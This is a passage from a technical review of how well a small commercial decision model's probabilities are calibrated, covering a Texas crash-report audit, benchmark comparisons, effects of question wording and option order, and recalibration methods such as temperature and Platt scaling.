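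The small model has no error against the large model's probabilities, but it has an ECE of 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 against the staff's labels because it copied the large model's mistake about threats to cancel. A second small model that returned 0.50 for those tickets would have no error against the staff's labels and an error of 0.06 against the large model's probabilities. The choice of reference therefore reverses the ranking of the two small models.

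Averaging the answers of two large models halves an error that only one of them makes, but leaves a shared error unchanged. Denney and DiGiuseppe went beyond comparing models and checked against human judges because the models might share errors. Tang and Zheng see the same risk in programs that use a larger model as a backup, because the larger model may repeat Jev's confident errors.

Guo and colleagues compared Jev and an automatic scorer, a reference of this kind, with human labels for chatbot replies to harmful requests. Jev made 60 errors and the scorer made 87, and they shared 29 errors. If the scorer had been the reference, Jev would have appeared to make 89 errors, but the human labels agreed with Jev on 58 of them. The 29 shared errors, almost half of Jev's real ones, would have counted as correct answers. Guo and colleagues used these labels to choose the wording of Jev's question,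 which makes Jev's error count somewhat low but doesn't affect the scorer's errors.

### An audit against crash forms and human coders

In the crash-report study that Tang and Zheng describe, Rafe and Das tested Jev against two references on the same population. After a crash in Texas, a police officer fills in a form with fixed fields and writes a short account called the narrative. Officers sometimes mention in the narrative that a driver was texting or fell asleep but leave the matching field empty.

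Rafe and Das had about five million narratives from 2017 to 2025. Jev first answered ten screening questions on 499,500 of them. It then answered all 27 questions on 195,857, which cost $30.22. Of these, 150,000 were a random sample, which Rafe and Das used for all their population estimates. They picked the rest to collect more cases of rare factors such as pregnancy.

The audit covers the 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a driver had used drugs. Nine of them match coded fields on the form, which were the first reference. The second reference was human judgments on 400 narratives.

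On every question, fewer than 3% of the narratives scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so a simple random sample of 400 would contain at most about a dozen such scores per question. To choose the 400, Rafe and Das therefore divided the scores for each question into five bands, with edges at 0.05, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95, and drew narratives until each band had 30 to 40 cases or came as close as possible. Coders answered every question on which a narrative scored at least 0.05, plus three randomly chosen questions on which it scored lower.

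This sample contains far more middling scores than a random sample would, so the results needed weights. For each question, the weights make each band count in proportion to its share of the 150,000 random narratives. If 1% of them fall in a band, that band contributes 1% of the result, however many of its narratives the coders read. The weighted judgments give only about as much precision as half as many equally weighted ones.

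The three coders were a practitioner who reads police shorthand, a researcher in transport safety and a careful non-specialist. They had the same definitions as Jev but did not see Jev's scores, the coded fields or each other's answers. They were to label only what the officer had written, so if an expert would guess that a driver was drunk but the officer had not written it, the correct label was "no". Rafe and Das included the non-specialist because two experts might both fill in the same missing detail and agree on a wrong answer.

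At least two coders answered each question. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.95 and 1.00 for each pair of coders. Rafe and Das dropped 49 disputed or unclear cases, leaving 2,416 labels, each for one question about one narrative.

### Too high on average and not extreme enough

Against these labels, Jev's ECE over all 16 questions was 0.0231, with a 95% interval of 0.0212 to 0.0245. Its mean probability of yes was 4.8%, and the base rate was 2.7%. The difference of 2.1 points accounts for nearly all of the ECE, so Jev's main error was assigning too high a probability to yes.

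The scores were also not extreme enough, with a slope of 1.63. That may seem to contradict the first finding, since scores that are too high sound overconfident. The fitted line, with its intercept of −0.82, shows how both can be true:

| Jev's score | Real frequency according to the line |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.79 | 79% |
| 0.95 | 98% |

Scores above about 0.79 are slightly too low and scores below it are too high, so the scores cover too narrow a range. The average is too high because most narratives don't mention a given factor and have scores near the bottom. If 100 narratives score 0.10 and 10 score 0.95, the scores add up to 19.5 cases, but the line predicts only about 11.

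The F1 score was 0.908 across all 16 questions, but this pooled score hides poor results on some of them. It was at least 0.85 on 11 questions and below 0.70 on four. When Jev gave a probability above 0.5 to "an occupant was not wearing a seat belt", the coders agreed only 29% of the time. On mechanical failure, Jev's positive answers were nearly always right, but it missed 46% of the cases.

### Why agreement depended on the reference but calibration hardly did

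For drug involvement, Jev's agreement with the coders had a kappa of 0.96, but its agreement with the form had a kappa of only 0.48. The ECE was nearly the same, at 0.023 against the coders and 0.020 against the form. The counts for the 150,000 random narratives explain the low kappa:

| | Drugs recorded on the form | No drugs recorded on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's score above 0.5 | 391 | 452 |
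| Jev's score 0.5 or below | 374 | 148,783 |

Jev and the form agree in 99.449% of cases. But drugs are so rare that two unrelated sources with the same shares of yes would agree in 98.934%. Kappa is the actual improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.99449 − 0.98934) / (1 − 0.98934) ≈ 0.48

The many narratives without drugs therefore contribute almost nothing to kappa, which depends on the 1,217 cases where Jev, the form or both indicate drugs. In 826 of these, only one of the two does. Some of these disagreements arise because the coded field also draws on drug test results, which the officer may not mention in the narrative.

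ECE, by contrast, counts every narrative equally. Jev's mean probability of drugs was 2.50%, while the form's rate was 0.51%, and the ECE against the form equals that difference of 1.99 percentage points. The coders' rate was about 0.4%, so the gap against them was about the same size. Most of the gap comes from the many narratives that neither the form nor the coders labeled as involving drugs, and to which Jev gave slightly too high a probability. Changing the labels of 826 narratives, 0.55% of the total, can't change the ECE by more than 0.55 percentage points.

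ECE does depend on the reference when the references have different base rates. According to the form, about 1.7% of the crashes involved an occupant without a seat belt, but the coders found this in only 0.2% of the narratives. Officers routinely fill in the belt field but rarely mention belts in the narrative. Jev's mean probability was 2.8%, so its ECE was 0.012 against the form and 0.027 against the coders. Jev looks better calibrated against the form, although Jev and the form mostly identify different crashes (kappa 0.10).

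An incomplete record can also make calibration look better or worse than it is. Suppose Jev gives 0.10 to a group of narratives, and officers ticked the phone field for only half of those that mention a phone. If 20% mention a phone, the recorded share is 10% and the score looks correct when it should be 0.20. If 10% do, the score is correct, but the recorded share is 5% and the score looks twice as high as it should be. Rafe and Das prove that if the recorded share is at or above the score everywhere, such omissions can only reduce the measured error. Jev's scores were mostly too high, so that condition did not hold in their data.

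Across the nine questions with a coded field, the median ratio of the two ECEs was 1.0, with a range of 0.8 to 2.2. Kappa was lower against the form on all nine, by a median of 0.26.

The choice of reference also affects how much checking an agency plans for. Rafe and Das calculated what share of Jev's positive answers people would need to check for 90% of the unchecked ones to be right. With the form as the reference, people would need to check essentially all of them on eight of the nine questions, which for Texas means opening about 62,000 narratives a year. With the coders as the reference, people would need to check 0.8% over all 16 questions together, but 72% on the question about driving the wrong way.

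Human coders also judged whether Jev or the form was right when they disagreed. In the labelled sample, 41% of Jev's positive answers on the nine questions concerned factors missing from the form. The coders confirmed 59% of these, compared with 99% of the positive answers that matched the form. They confirmed 90% of the missing factors for phone use, so most of those cases are probably omissions from the form. For seat belts they confirmed 15%, so most of those are probably Jev's errors.

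For drugs it was 52%, which is hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.96. More than half of Jev's positive answers on drugs were missing from the form. If only about half of those were right, roughly 74% of all its positive answers on drugs would be correct, but the human comparison gives 92%. The labelled sample contained only eight positive cases for drugs, so neither figure is reliable.

### Scores that cannot go below 0.01

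The lowest yes-or-no score that Jev returns is 0.01. Rafe and Das found no zero in 2.4 million answers. This rules out calibration for any category with a base rate below 1%, and the proof is short:

1. If the scores are calibrated, a share p of the cases with score p are positive, for every p.
2. Averaging over all cases, the base rate therefore equals the mean score.
3. No score is below 0.01, so the mean score is at least 0.01.
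4. The base rate must then be at least 0.01, so a category with a lower base rate can't have calibrated scores.

The proof also gives a minimum ECE of 0.01 − b for any base rate b below 1%, because the mean score is at least 0.01 and ECE is never smaller than the gap between the mean score and the base rate. A model that could return zero would avoid this minimum if it did so often enough, which at a base rate of 0.2% means for at least 80% of cases.

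By the form's figures, four of the nine factors have rates below 1%: drugs, phone use, driving the wrong way and medical emergencies. For these, the lower limit on Jev's scores leads to a minimum ECE between 0.0046 and 0.0057. Jev's measured ECE for drugs was 0.020, so the limit explains only about a quarter of that error.

For pregnancy, the lower limit on scores explains most of the overestimate. The coders found a pregnant person in 0.2% of the narratives, but Jev's mean score was 1.2%. Four fifths of that mean came from narratives with the lowest possible score, 0.01. Texas produces about 557,600 narratives a year. Even if every one got that score, the scores would add up to about 5,600 pregnancies, compared with about 1,100 at the coders' rate.

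Jev sometimes gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of exactly 0. This happened in 6.2% of cases in Islam's test with 77 categories of banking message. Neither changing the threshold nor falling back on Jev's second choice can recover the correct answer in these cases.

### Recalibration, and two larger models

The same human labels can also be used to correct the scores. Rafe and Das fitted a simple correction on half of the narratives and measured the error on the other half, repeating this for 50 different splits. The pooled ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069, and the slope moved from 1.63 to 0.97. The correction also removes the lower limit of 0.01 on the scores. Labeling took each coder about 3.4 hours at the median speed.

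An agency would normally correct each question separately, which requires enough positive cases for each. Eleven of the 16 questions had at least 20 positive cases. The correction lowered the ECE for ten of them and raised it slightly for mechanical failure, from 0.032 to 0.034.

Rafe and Das also asked two larger models to state a probability for the same questions and narratives:

| Model | F1 | ECE | Slope | Brier score |
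|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 | 0.0045 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 | 0.0025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 | 0.0056 |

The most accurate model had the worst ECE. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best calibrated but had the worst Brier score, because missing 19% of the positive cases raised its score more than good calibration lowered it. The comparison somewhat favours the larger models, because they could reason before answering and saw narratives in batches of 20. The difference in F1 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Jev is small enough to be due to chance.

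According to paddo, Fable 5.1 is one of TypeSafe's two reference models. On the crash narratives, Fable's stated probabilities were too high on average, like Jev's, and its slope was further from 1 than Jev's. A model that matched Fable's probabilities exactly would have been less well calibrated against the coders than Jev was. TypeSafe may obtain its reference probabilities in another way, and the result might differ on other tasks, but the audit gives no reason to assume that a more accurate model supplies better probabilities.

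### Limits of the audit

The audit covers one state, one set of questions and version 1.13 of Jev. Officers elsewhere may write differently, and Rafe and Das warn that their correction would fail where the factors are more or less common than in Texas. Results for a later version exist only for other tasks. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, version 1.14 had an ECE of 0.019 when choosing the better of two answers, the lowest of the models tested, but this is weak evidence about its scores for rare events in police reports. Some factors were too rare for firm conclusions even in Texas. Only five labelled narratives mentioned an occupant without a seat belt, and five described a deliberate crash.

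Dropping the 49 disputed or unclear cases had little effect on the pooled figures. Counting all of them as errors by Jev lowers the F1 score from 0.908 to 0.875 and leaves the ECE almost unchanged, at 0.0228. But 39 of the 49 had scores between 0.3 and 0.95, a range that contains few narratives and so counts little toward the pooled ECE. If two coders disagree about a narrative, a score of 0.5 may correctly predict how one reader would answer. Because Rafe and Das removed such cases, their audit can't show whether Jev's middling scores reflect disagreement among people.

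## How the question and its wording change calibration

After a company has chosen its population and labels, it still has to decide what to ask. A decision model receives its question with every call, so its probabilities depend on the question type, the options, their order and the wording as well as on the text. In the definition of calibration, a "case" is therefore the whole request, both text and question.

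Changing the list of options can change a probability substantially, even for the same message. The message about the card charged twice had scores of 2.80 for billing, 0.96 for technical and 0 for sales, which gave billing a probability of 0.82. If the company adds a fourth option, refunds, and the model gives it a score of 2.50, the softmax returns 0.51 for billing, 0.38 for refunds, 0.08 for technical and 0.03 for sales. A program with a threshold of 0.8 would then pass the message to a person.

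Questions can also hide each other's errors when a tester pools them, just as customers can.

### Jev on 37 public datasets

Deußer and colleagues ran the broadest test so far. They wrote one request template for each of 37 public datasets, tried each one on 20 examples, and then left it unchanged. They also put the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. They read these models' probabilities from the next token, much as in Tahir's demonstration.

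Jev's Choice probabilities were well calibrated overall. Against its pooled ECE of 0.028, Qwen had 0.063 and Gemma 0.208. Gemma was right 72.8% of the time with a mean top-answer probability of 0.936. The figures for single datasets vary much more:

| What the question was about | Type | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE | Qwen's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 languages a text is in | Choice | 99.6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
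| School science questions | Choice | 98.8% | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Requests to a digital assistant, 151 options | Choice | 89.5% | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Sentiment of financial news | Choice | 73.0% | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, 18 languages | Choice | 64.0% | 0.165 | 0.142 |
| Emotion of a short text | Choice | 58.5% | 0.279 | 0.249 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | Noul | 85.0% | 0.040 | 0.056 |
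| Whether a passage supports a yes answer | Noul | 91.3% | 0.043 | 0.090 |

Jev's calibration error tended to be higher where its accuracy was lower (rank correlation −0.83), and on 20 of the 22 Choice datasets its mean top-answer probability was higher than its accuracy. Some of the error on the emotions dataset may come from its labels, which were derived from hashtags.

Yes-or-no questions behaved differently, and the error depended on how many of them a request contained:

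| Questions per text | Mean probability of yes | Share of yes labels | Jev's ECE | Qwen's ECE | Gemma's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Noul question | 0.465 | 0.518 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| One Noul question for each of many labels | 0.209 | 0.041 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev's probabilities of yes were slightly too low in the first group and far too high in the second. Jev answers each question of a request separately, so the answers can't reflect that usually only one or two of the 28 emotions apply to a text. At the averages in the table, the probabilities for 28 such questions would add up to almost six emotions per text, but the labels contain about one.

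Each row pools answers from more than one dataset. In the first row, at least half of the answers come from one dataset on whether a document supports a claim. That row also includes the German contract clauses, on which Jev's probabilities were far too high. In the second row, about 85% of the answers come from one dataset of emotions.

### What a better threshold repairs

For four of the datasets, Deußer and colleagues also chose a threshold for each question using 1,000 training or validation examples. Using these thresholds instead of 0.5 raised Jev's F1 from 0.499 to 0.748 on contract clauses that may be unfair to consumers, and from 0.243 to 0.353 on the emotions, averaged over the labels. F1 did not change on the German clauses, because 0.5 was already the best threshold on the training examples.

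The new thresholds are also evidence about calibration. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of all alarms and all actual positives. Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is therefore half the best F1 and never higher than 0.5. The median threshold for Jev's emotion labels was 0.86, so its probabilities of yes must be much too high.

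Tuning the threshold corrects the decisions but doesn't change the probabilities, so sums and cost calculations based on them would still be wrong.

### Questions with known odds

When a question has known odds, a tester can check each single answer instead of comparing groups.

Islam quotes one such test, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, which used 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev, asked a Choice question, picked face 1 every time with a mean probability of 82.9%, but face 1 came up on only 19.0% of the rolls. *The Dark Side of Jev* (AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar, 2026) made these two figures its headline. The error is in the probability, which should have been about 0.17. The low accuracy is expected, since no pick can beat one in six in the long run, and 76 hits where 67 are expected is ordinary luck. Because the 400 rolls repeat a single question, they establish one large error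 but don't show how common such errors are. The same is true of the fair coin to which Jev gave a 0.92 chance of heads.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* introduced a broader dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, with 92 probability problems that range from plain statements of the odds to conditional probabilities and repeated Bayesian updates. In one problem, a collection contains 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs", and the statement to judge is that an object drawn at random is a zor, which has a probability of 0.8. Most problems appear in several equivalent forms, such as a table, a ratio, prose, or the same facts with irrelevant details added, for a total of 365 items.

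Each item went to Jev as all three question types. Noul asked whether the proposition was true, Choice offered "False" and "True", and Score offered ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true", whose average served as the probability. Each answer is the mean of ten calls. The table also includes SemIf, an open model that answers only Choice questions:

| Model and question type | Mean distance from the true probability | Mean distance between equivalent forms |
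|---|---|---|
| Jev, Noul | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Jev, Score | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.371 | 0.117 |

Choice gave "True" too much probability, and when the true probability was above one half it tended to return values close to 1. The example item lists "False" before "True", so a preference for the first option can't explain the excess probability on "True".

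The paper proposes that Jev's answer has a hidden third part, "uncertain", which Choice drops before rescaling the other two. If the parts are 0.400 true, 0.367 uncertain and 0.233 false, Choice returns 0.400 / 0.633, or 0.632. A program that acts on the top answer would then treat a statement as true when it is more likely false. Reversing the fitted formula cut the mean error of Choice from 0.236 to 0.120, almost exactly the error of Score. This is expected, because the formula was fitted to the relation between Score and Choice answers. Asking a Score or Noul question instead would be simpler. The paper notes that its results don't prove that a third truth value exists inside Jev.

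### Why Choice looks good in one test and bad in the other

Deußer and colleagues found Choice well calibrated, but it was the worst calibrated of the three types on Sys1Cal-v1. They measured ECE, which lets errors on single cases cancel, whereas Sys1Cal-v1 uses the mean distance, which counts every error in full. At company A, the score of 0.7 for both outage reports and refund requests gives an ECE of zero but a mean distance of 0.2. An ECE of 0.028 therefore can't be compared directly with a mean distance of 0.236.

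I think the kind of uncertainty probably affects these numbers more. Most texts in the public datasets have one right answer that a good reader can find.

On half of the 22 Choice datasets, Jev was right at least 88% of the time, so a probability near 1 is usually justified there. In Sys1Cal-v1, the text states the odds, and nobody can know more than that. A model that moves towards certainty as soon as one option looks better therefore loses little on those Choice datasets but a lot on Sys1Cal-v1.

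The public datasets also can't separate the effect of question type from that of the task, because each uses the type that suits its task. Sys1Cal-v1 puts the same propositions in all three forms, so it is better evidence about question types, though only for short artificial problems. On ordinary text, the difference between types can disappear. *TypedBench* asked whether a customer was angry, once as a yes-or-no question and once as a Choice between yes and no, and each model gave nearly the same probabilities both times, though anger is easy to spot in those tickets.

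Deußer and colleagues found the same dependence on the task when Jev chose moves in games. In blackjack, where the best move follows from the visible cards, Jev was underconfident when it gave its choice a probability below 0.6, as those choices were optimal 72.7% of the time. In FrozenLake, a game on slippery ice where a move can slide sideways into a hole, its mean top-answer probability was about 0.70, but its moves were optimal only 29.9% of the time. Explaining the strategy in the request didn't help. The failure largely disappeared only when each option listed the squares where the move could end.

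### The same rule in other words

*TypedBench* measures the effect of wording with generated texts whose labels follow from a stated rule. For ticket priority, the rule gives 0 points for a question, 1 for a request, and 2 if the customer is blocked or money is at stake. It adds 1 point if the customer is angry and 1 for a gold or enterprise account, for a maximum of 4. An angry enterprise customer who wants an email address changed gets a priority of 3.

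The benchmark tested Jev on this rule in its original wording and in five paraphrases, using the same 500 tickets each time. Accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6%, a spread of 24 points, with a median of 87.4%. Deliberately misleading wordings, such as one hinting that most tickets are a 1, lowered accuracy further. The spread was 12 to 18 points for Kev, a family of open decision models, and 15 and 7 points for two versions of Laya, though Laya was about as accurate as always giving the most common level. A small model trained on the task got every ticket right, and rewording can't affect it because the question isn't part of its input.

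Because of this spread, if Jev's mean top-answer probability were the same for the best and worst wordings, it would differ from the accuracy on one of them by at least 12 points. A model can stay calibrated when the user rewrites the question only if its probabilities fall along with its accuracy.

Wording matters for yes-or-no questions too. Jev was 23 points less accurate when asked "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" than when asked whether an email was phishing.

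The direction of the error also changed from question to question. *TypedBench* compares each ECE with its chance value, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show from noise alone. Jev's ECE was 2.2 times the chance value for ticket priority and 4.3 times for phishing, and in both cases its probabilities were not extreme enough. When Jev sorted messages to a chatbot into harmless messages, jailbreaks, injected instructions and harmful requests, its ECE was 2.8 times the chance value and its probabilities were too extreme.

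Underconfidence can lead to bad decisions even when nearly every top answer is right. Jev classified 98.4% of the phishing test emails correctly. If missing an attack is as bad as raising 20 false alarms, a program should flag every email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a probability above that threshold, so the program would have flagged 498 of the 500 emails, about half of them legitimate.

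Two further experiments removed something needed to answer the question correctly. Without the customer's account type, two priority levels fitted each ticket equally well, yet Jev still put an average of 0.89 on its top level, while the Kev models put between 0.28 and 0.51 on theirs. When the correct team was missing from the list of options, Jev's mean confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Adding "none of the above" helped only partly, since Jev chose it for 56% of those tickets.

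### Answers to linked questions

Some errors of this kind can be found without knowing the correct labels. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tests Jev on 160 texts to which exactly one of three labels applies. In 100 of them, one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other 60 are medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. For each label, the paper asks Jev whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two does. It also asks a Choice question with all three labels.

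Since exactly one label is right for every text, the average probabilities have to take certain values whatever the right labels are:

| Question | Average required | Jev's average |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 |
| Is the label either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 |

The excess of 0.047 in the first row is a calibration error, because a third of those statements are true. It adds up across the labels, so Jev's three separate probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. A Choice question can't show this error because its probabilities always sum to 1.

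The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what repeating identical calls would produce. In 31 of 480 pairs, Jev gave both more than 0.5, so a program with that threshold would have accepted both. The average difference was 0.142 when Jev's first answer was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. When Li and colleagues read Qwen's probabilities from the next token, the average difference was 0.293. Asking Qwen to write down a probability reduced it to 0.122.

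For the same label, Jev's yes-or-no probability and its Choice probability differed by 0.091 on average. Rescaling the yes-or-no probabilities to sum to 1 did not bring them closer. A threshold that works for one type of question may therefore fail for the other, and TypeSafe advises users against reusing thresholds this way. Part of the disagreement may be sensitivity to wording, since Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing, differed by 0.060. The study used only one wording for each form, so it did not test this separately.

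### The names and order of the options

Li and colleagues also mention work by Sun and colleagues showing that a decision model can follow an option's name instead of its description. If a company names an option "urgent" and describes it as "the customer has written twice", the model's answer may depend mostly on the name.

The order of the options matters as well, at least for open language models. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary language models into decision models by reading the probabilities of the option letters. Reversing a list of 20 options changed the answer in about a third of cases, averaged over eleven models. The models favoured certain letters regardless of the text, and also favoured certain positions in the list.

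Zhang and colleagues correct for position by asking the question once for each rotation of the list, so that every option appears once in every position, and averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. A case with two options shows why logarithms are the right choice. Suppose the model's score for billing is 0.4 higher than its score for technical, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 0.8. With billing first, the difference is 1.2 and the probability of billing is 0.77. With billing second, the difference is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40. Averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives 0.60, the same probability as a difference of 0.4 with no position bonus, while the plain average of the two probabilities is 0.585.

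The correction is exact only if the position bonus doesn't depend on the option, and in real models it does to some extent. Rotation cut the share of answers that changed when the list was reversed from 33% to 14% on a set of banking messages, and from 33% to 18% on a set of newsgroup posts. Accuracy rose by 7 points on the banking messages and 6 on the newsgroup posts. To correct the bias towards certain letters, Zhang and colleagues divide by each letter's average probability over many unlabelled inputs, which assumes that no category is extremely common. On a larger test with 46,320 decisions, this division lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

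Removing these biases did little to improve calibration. With both corrections, the ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.223 on the banking messages and rose from 0.276 to 0.285 on the newsgroup posts. A probability that no longer depends on the order of the list can still be far too high. Only labelled cases brought the error down to about 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues did not test Jev this way. A user could send Jev the same question once for each rotation of the list of options, which would multiply a very small price by the number of options. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would need an adjustment, however, because Jev sometimes gives an option a probability of exactly 0, which has no logarithm.

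### Safety and moderation

Classifiers that screen messages for abuse or attacks are a common use of small models, and here the exact question matters a great deal. Deußer and colleagues report these calibration errors, each for the first yes-or-no question in the request:

| Dataset | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages to a chatbot | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| OpenAI's moderation examples | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.065 |
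| Hateful statements about groups | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.155 |
| Prompt injections | 0.236 | 0.248 | 0.322 |

The chatbot messages came with two questions, one about toxicity and one about jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules). Tuning the threshold barely changed Jev's F1 for toxicity (0.786 to 0.793), but raised it from 0.717 to 0.833 for jailbreaking, where the best threshold was 0.85. The ECE of 0.016 covers only toxicity, so it doesn't show that the jailbreaking probabilities on the same messages are too high.

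On prompt injections, Jev's scores were too low, the opposite of its error on the jailbreaking question. Every prompt it scored above 0.5 was an injection, but it caught only 30 of the 60 in the dataset. Its AUC was 0.982, so injections nearly always ranked above harmless prompts, and a lower threshold would have caught many more. Raising the threshold, as the jailbreaking results suggested, would have made Jev miss more injections.

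*TypedBench* includes 300 generated messages of this type. Jev and the largest Kev model, which has 9 billion weights, correctly decided whether to block every message. The Kev model with 0.8 billion weights was right 71% of the time, and the two versions of Laya were right 70% and 61% of the time. The ECE of the smaller models was between 2.7 and 5.7 times the chance value. Generated messages are easier to classify than real attacks, which change as attackers adapt. *TypedBench* cites a study by Fomin that found the usual tests of guardrail classifiers overstate their AUC on unfamiliar datasets by 8 to 16 points.

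### What one average over many tasks can show

Averaged over the 33 datasets with a Choice or Noul question, Jev's ECE was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.075, but there were large differences on individual datasets. Jev's ECE was lower on 19 datasets, equal on two and higher on 12. Without the 755 German contract clauses, Jev's average would be 0.068 and Qwen's would still be 0.075. Weighting by the number of answers, as in the pooled Choice figures, makes Jev look more than twice as well calibrated as Qwen.

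An average ECE across datasets is useful for spotting a model whose probabilities are usually bad. Gemma's ECE was higher than Jev's on 29 of the 33 datasets, and no reasonable choice of weights would reverse their ranking. The average is much less useful for judging calibration on a company's own question. Jev's median ECE on the Choice datasets was 0.028, but it was above 0.10 on five of the 22, and a company can't tell whether its question resembles those five without labelling some cases.

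ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so the average doesn't show whether to raise or lower a threshold. The noise in ECE depends on the question too. With 500 cases, it ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 in *TypedBench*, depending on how spread out the probabilities were. *TypedBench* therefore doesn't compare raw ECE values between questions, and it recommends correcting calibration separately for each model, question type and question.

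## Recalibrating on one's own labelled cases

Researchers call such a correction recalibration. The user runs the model on labelled cases, fits a simple function that brings its scores closer to the observed frequencies, and applies that function to every later score. The model itself doesn't change, so this works even for Jev, whose weights TypeSafe keeps private. Molas also advises treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them on the user's own labels. The three best-known methods differ mainly in how many numbers they fit.

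### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Jev doesn't return its raw scores, but raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one is equivalent to dividing the raw scores by T.

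Suppose 100 labelled messages all got the probabilities from the first example, 0.82 for billing, 0.13 for technical and 0.05 for sales. Staff filed 61 of them under billing, 24 under technical and 15 under sales, so the model is overconfident. Setting T = 2 means taking the square root of each probability, which gives 0.906, 0.361 and 0.224, and dividing each by their sum, 1.490. The results are 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15, which match the shares staff filed under each label.

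The usual way to choose T is to minimise the average logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer:

| T | Billing / technical / sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.82 / 0.13 / 0.05 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.61 / 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.52 / 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.95 |

T = 2 fits best. Without it, a program with a threshold of 0.8 would have sent all 100 messages to the billing team, 39 of them wrongly. With it, the program will pass such messages to a person. The fit is this close only because every message got the same list. Real messages get many different lists, and the same T has to be applied to all of them.

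On a yes-or-no question, a temperature can't change a probability of 0.5, because both options have the same score and dividing both by T keeps them equal. In the audit of Texas crash reports, the fitted line put the real frequency at only 31% for a score of 0.5, and no temperature could have corrected that. A temperature also can't change probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested Jev without a temperature because about three quarters of Jev's answers put exactly 1.00 on one option.

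### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of corrected probability = a × log-odds of score + b

This is the same straight line that medical researchers use to measure slope and intercept, used here as a correction. For a yes-or-no question with b = 0, it is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/a. The added b moves all the probabilities up or down, so Platt scaling can correct scores that are too high on average, but it can't correct an error that doesn't follow a straight line. On the 1,000 messages scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, it lowers the ECE from 0.049 to about 0.028 but leaves the middle group's scores five points too high.

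Isotonic regression groups the cases with the same merging procedure as Dimitriadis and colleagues' reliability diagrams, then replaces each score with the observed frequency in its group. It can fit any curve that never decreases, so on the 1,000 messages it returns exactly the observed share for each of the three scores. It fits one value for each group left after merging, so the number of values isn't fixed in advance.

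That freedom is risky with few labels. In the earlier example of five tickets, the two with the highest scores, 0.6 and 0.8, were both urgent, so isotonic regression would assign a probability of 1 to every future ticket scored 0.8, based on only two cases.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression correct one probability at a time, usually that of the top answer. The other categories keep their old probabilities unless the user corrects each one separately and rescales the results to sum to 1.

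### What recalibration does to the ranking

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive a, keep tickets in the same order by probability of "urgent", so the AUC doesn't change. Platt scaling with a negative a reverses the order, which can happen when the scores rank worse than chance or there are very few labels. Isotonic regression never reverses two tickets, but it gives all the tickets in a merged group the same value, so it loses some of the order.

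With more than two options, temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within each message but can change which message has the higher top probability. Suppose one message has probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0, and another has 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the top values become 0.69 and 0.82.

Recalibration that uses only the score gives cases with the same score the same new probability. If company A's outage reports and refund requests both score 0.7, they will still share a probability afterwards. To tell them apart, the company would have to correct each kind of ticket separately, ask a better question or use another model.

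### Fifty labels for Jev

Islam, a data engineer at the software company Verne, also tried temperature scaling in the test of Jev on 1,232 banking messages from Banking77, a dataset with 77 categories called intents. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, and its mean confidence was 88.1%. The ECE of 0.086 equals the difference between the two, so Jev was overconfident across nearly the whole range. It was better calibrated at the top of the scale than in the middle, and 41% of its answers had a confidence of 1.0.

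Islam then split the messages at random 50 times, fitted one temperature on part of each split and measured the ECE on the rest:

| Labels used to fit the temperature | Median ECE on held-out messages |
|---|---|
| None | 0.092 |
| 50 | 0.059 |
| 400 | 0.058 |

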